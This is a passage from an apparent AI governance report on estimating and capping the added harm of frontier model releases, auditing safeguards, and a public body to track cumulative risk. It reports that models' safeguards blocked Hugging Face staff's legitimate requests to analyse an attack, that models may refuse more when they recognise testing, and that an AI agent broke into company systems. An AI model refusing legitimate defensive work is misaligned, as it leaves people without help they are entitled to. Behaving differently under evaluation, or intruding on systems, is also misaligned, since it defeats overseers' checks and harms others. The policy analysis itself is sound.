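Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate of harm by an exposure factor that depends on how a model is released. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. For a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that a company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies about $67 billion of added harm a year at full public access. They chose the inputs for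 illustration, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check because they have no evidence that any existing scheme achieves it.

Auditors would need to know how often banned users get back in, how often people trick the filters, and how well the company protects its model weights. A company can make its safeguards look good by having weak attackers test them, or it can relax the safeguards a month after the comparison. Tse and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model may refuse more in the test than in use. A developer that cited a competitor's model would need the same information about the competitor.

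Strong safeguards can also hurt defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the safeguards on leading models blocked the staff's requests for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, the staff finished the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2. A rule that rewards models for giving little measured help encourages filters that block everyone, unless the rule also measures how many legitimate requests the filters refuse.

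### A public body that tracks total risk

Most of these remedies need somebody to measure the total. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, the report of an expert meeting in Oxford, point out that "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively", although researchers mostly study companies one at a time. They want government AI safety institutes to provide the overview of threats that a single company can't get on its own. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want independent bodies to help set the thresholds and warn when models approach them. They don't regard industry associations as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

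Banking regulation offers a model for such a body. After the 2008 crisis, the international rules known as Basel III added protection for the financial system as a whole, since banks that each look sound can still fail together. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar layer of rules for AI, with an index of how fast the combined abilities of the leading laboratories are rising and lighter duties for small developers. It warns that fixed thresholds invite strategic behaviour. A developer facing a limit of 25% would have reason to aim for 24%. But the body could keep the baseline fixed and still tighten the limit when risk rises quickly.

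Such a body could start with hacking, where British and American testers have already run GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on the same 41 browser flaws. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits numerical limits because victims already report incidents and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Tracking would be weakest in biology, where a single successful attack could do the most damage and where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number.

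For hacking, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every company. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (units of text) per attempt. To allow for luck, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate to be above zero, but with the method they name, a single success meets that condition. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts also has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so its developer could avoid the safeguards through luck alone. Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, would need stronger safeguards under this standard if its testers used the same token limit.

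Anterola and colleagues call their standard verifiable but not yet enforceable. They note that California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asks Congress to build national rules on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress copied SB 53's limit on penalties, a company could choose its own baseline and still comply.

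The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead, so cutting its staff would be enough to weaken the check. By contrast, a company can't sell a 510(k) device until the FDA clears it, however long that takes. Railway and air regulators can also withhold approval.

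A body without a veto could still publish the total increase in risk, which would make it harder for a company to present each small increase in isolation. A veto in one country would not reach every developer. Britain and the United States could measure Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published the weights, but neither could have blocked the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes intergovernmental bodies among those that need to work on how risk accumulates.
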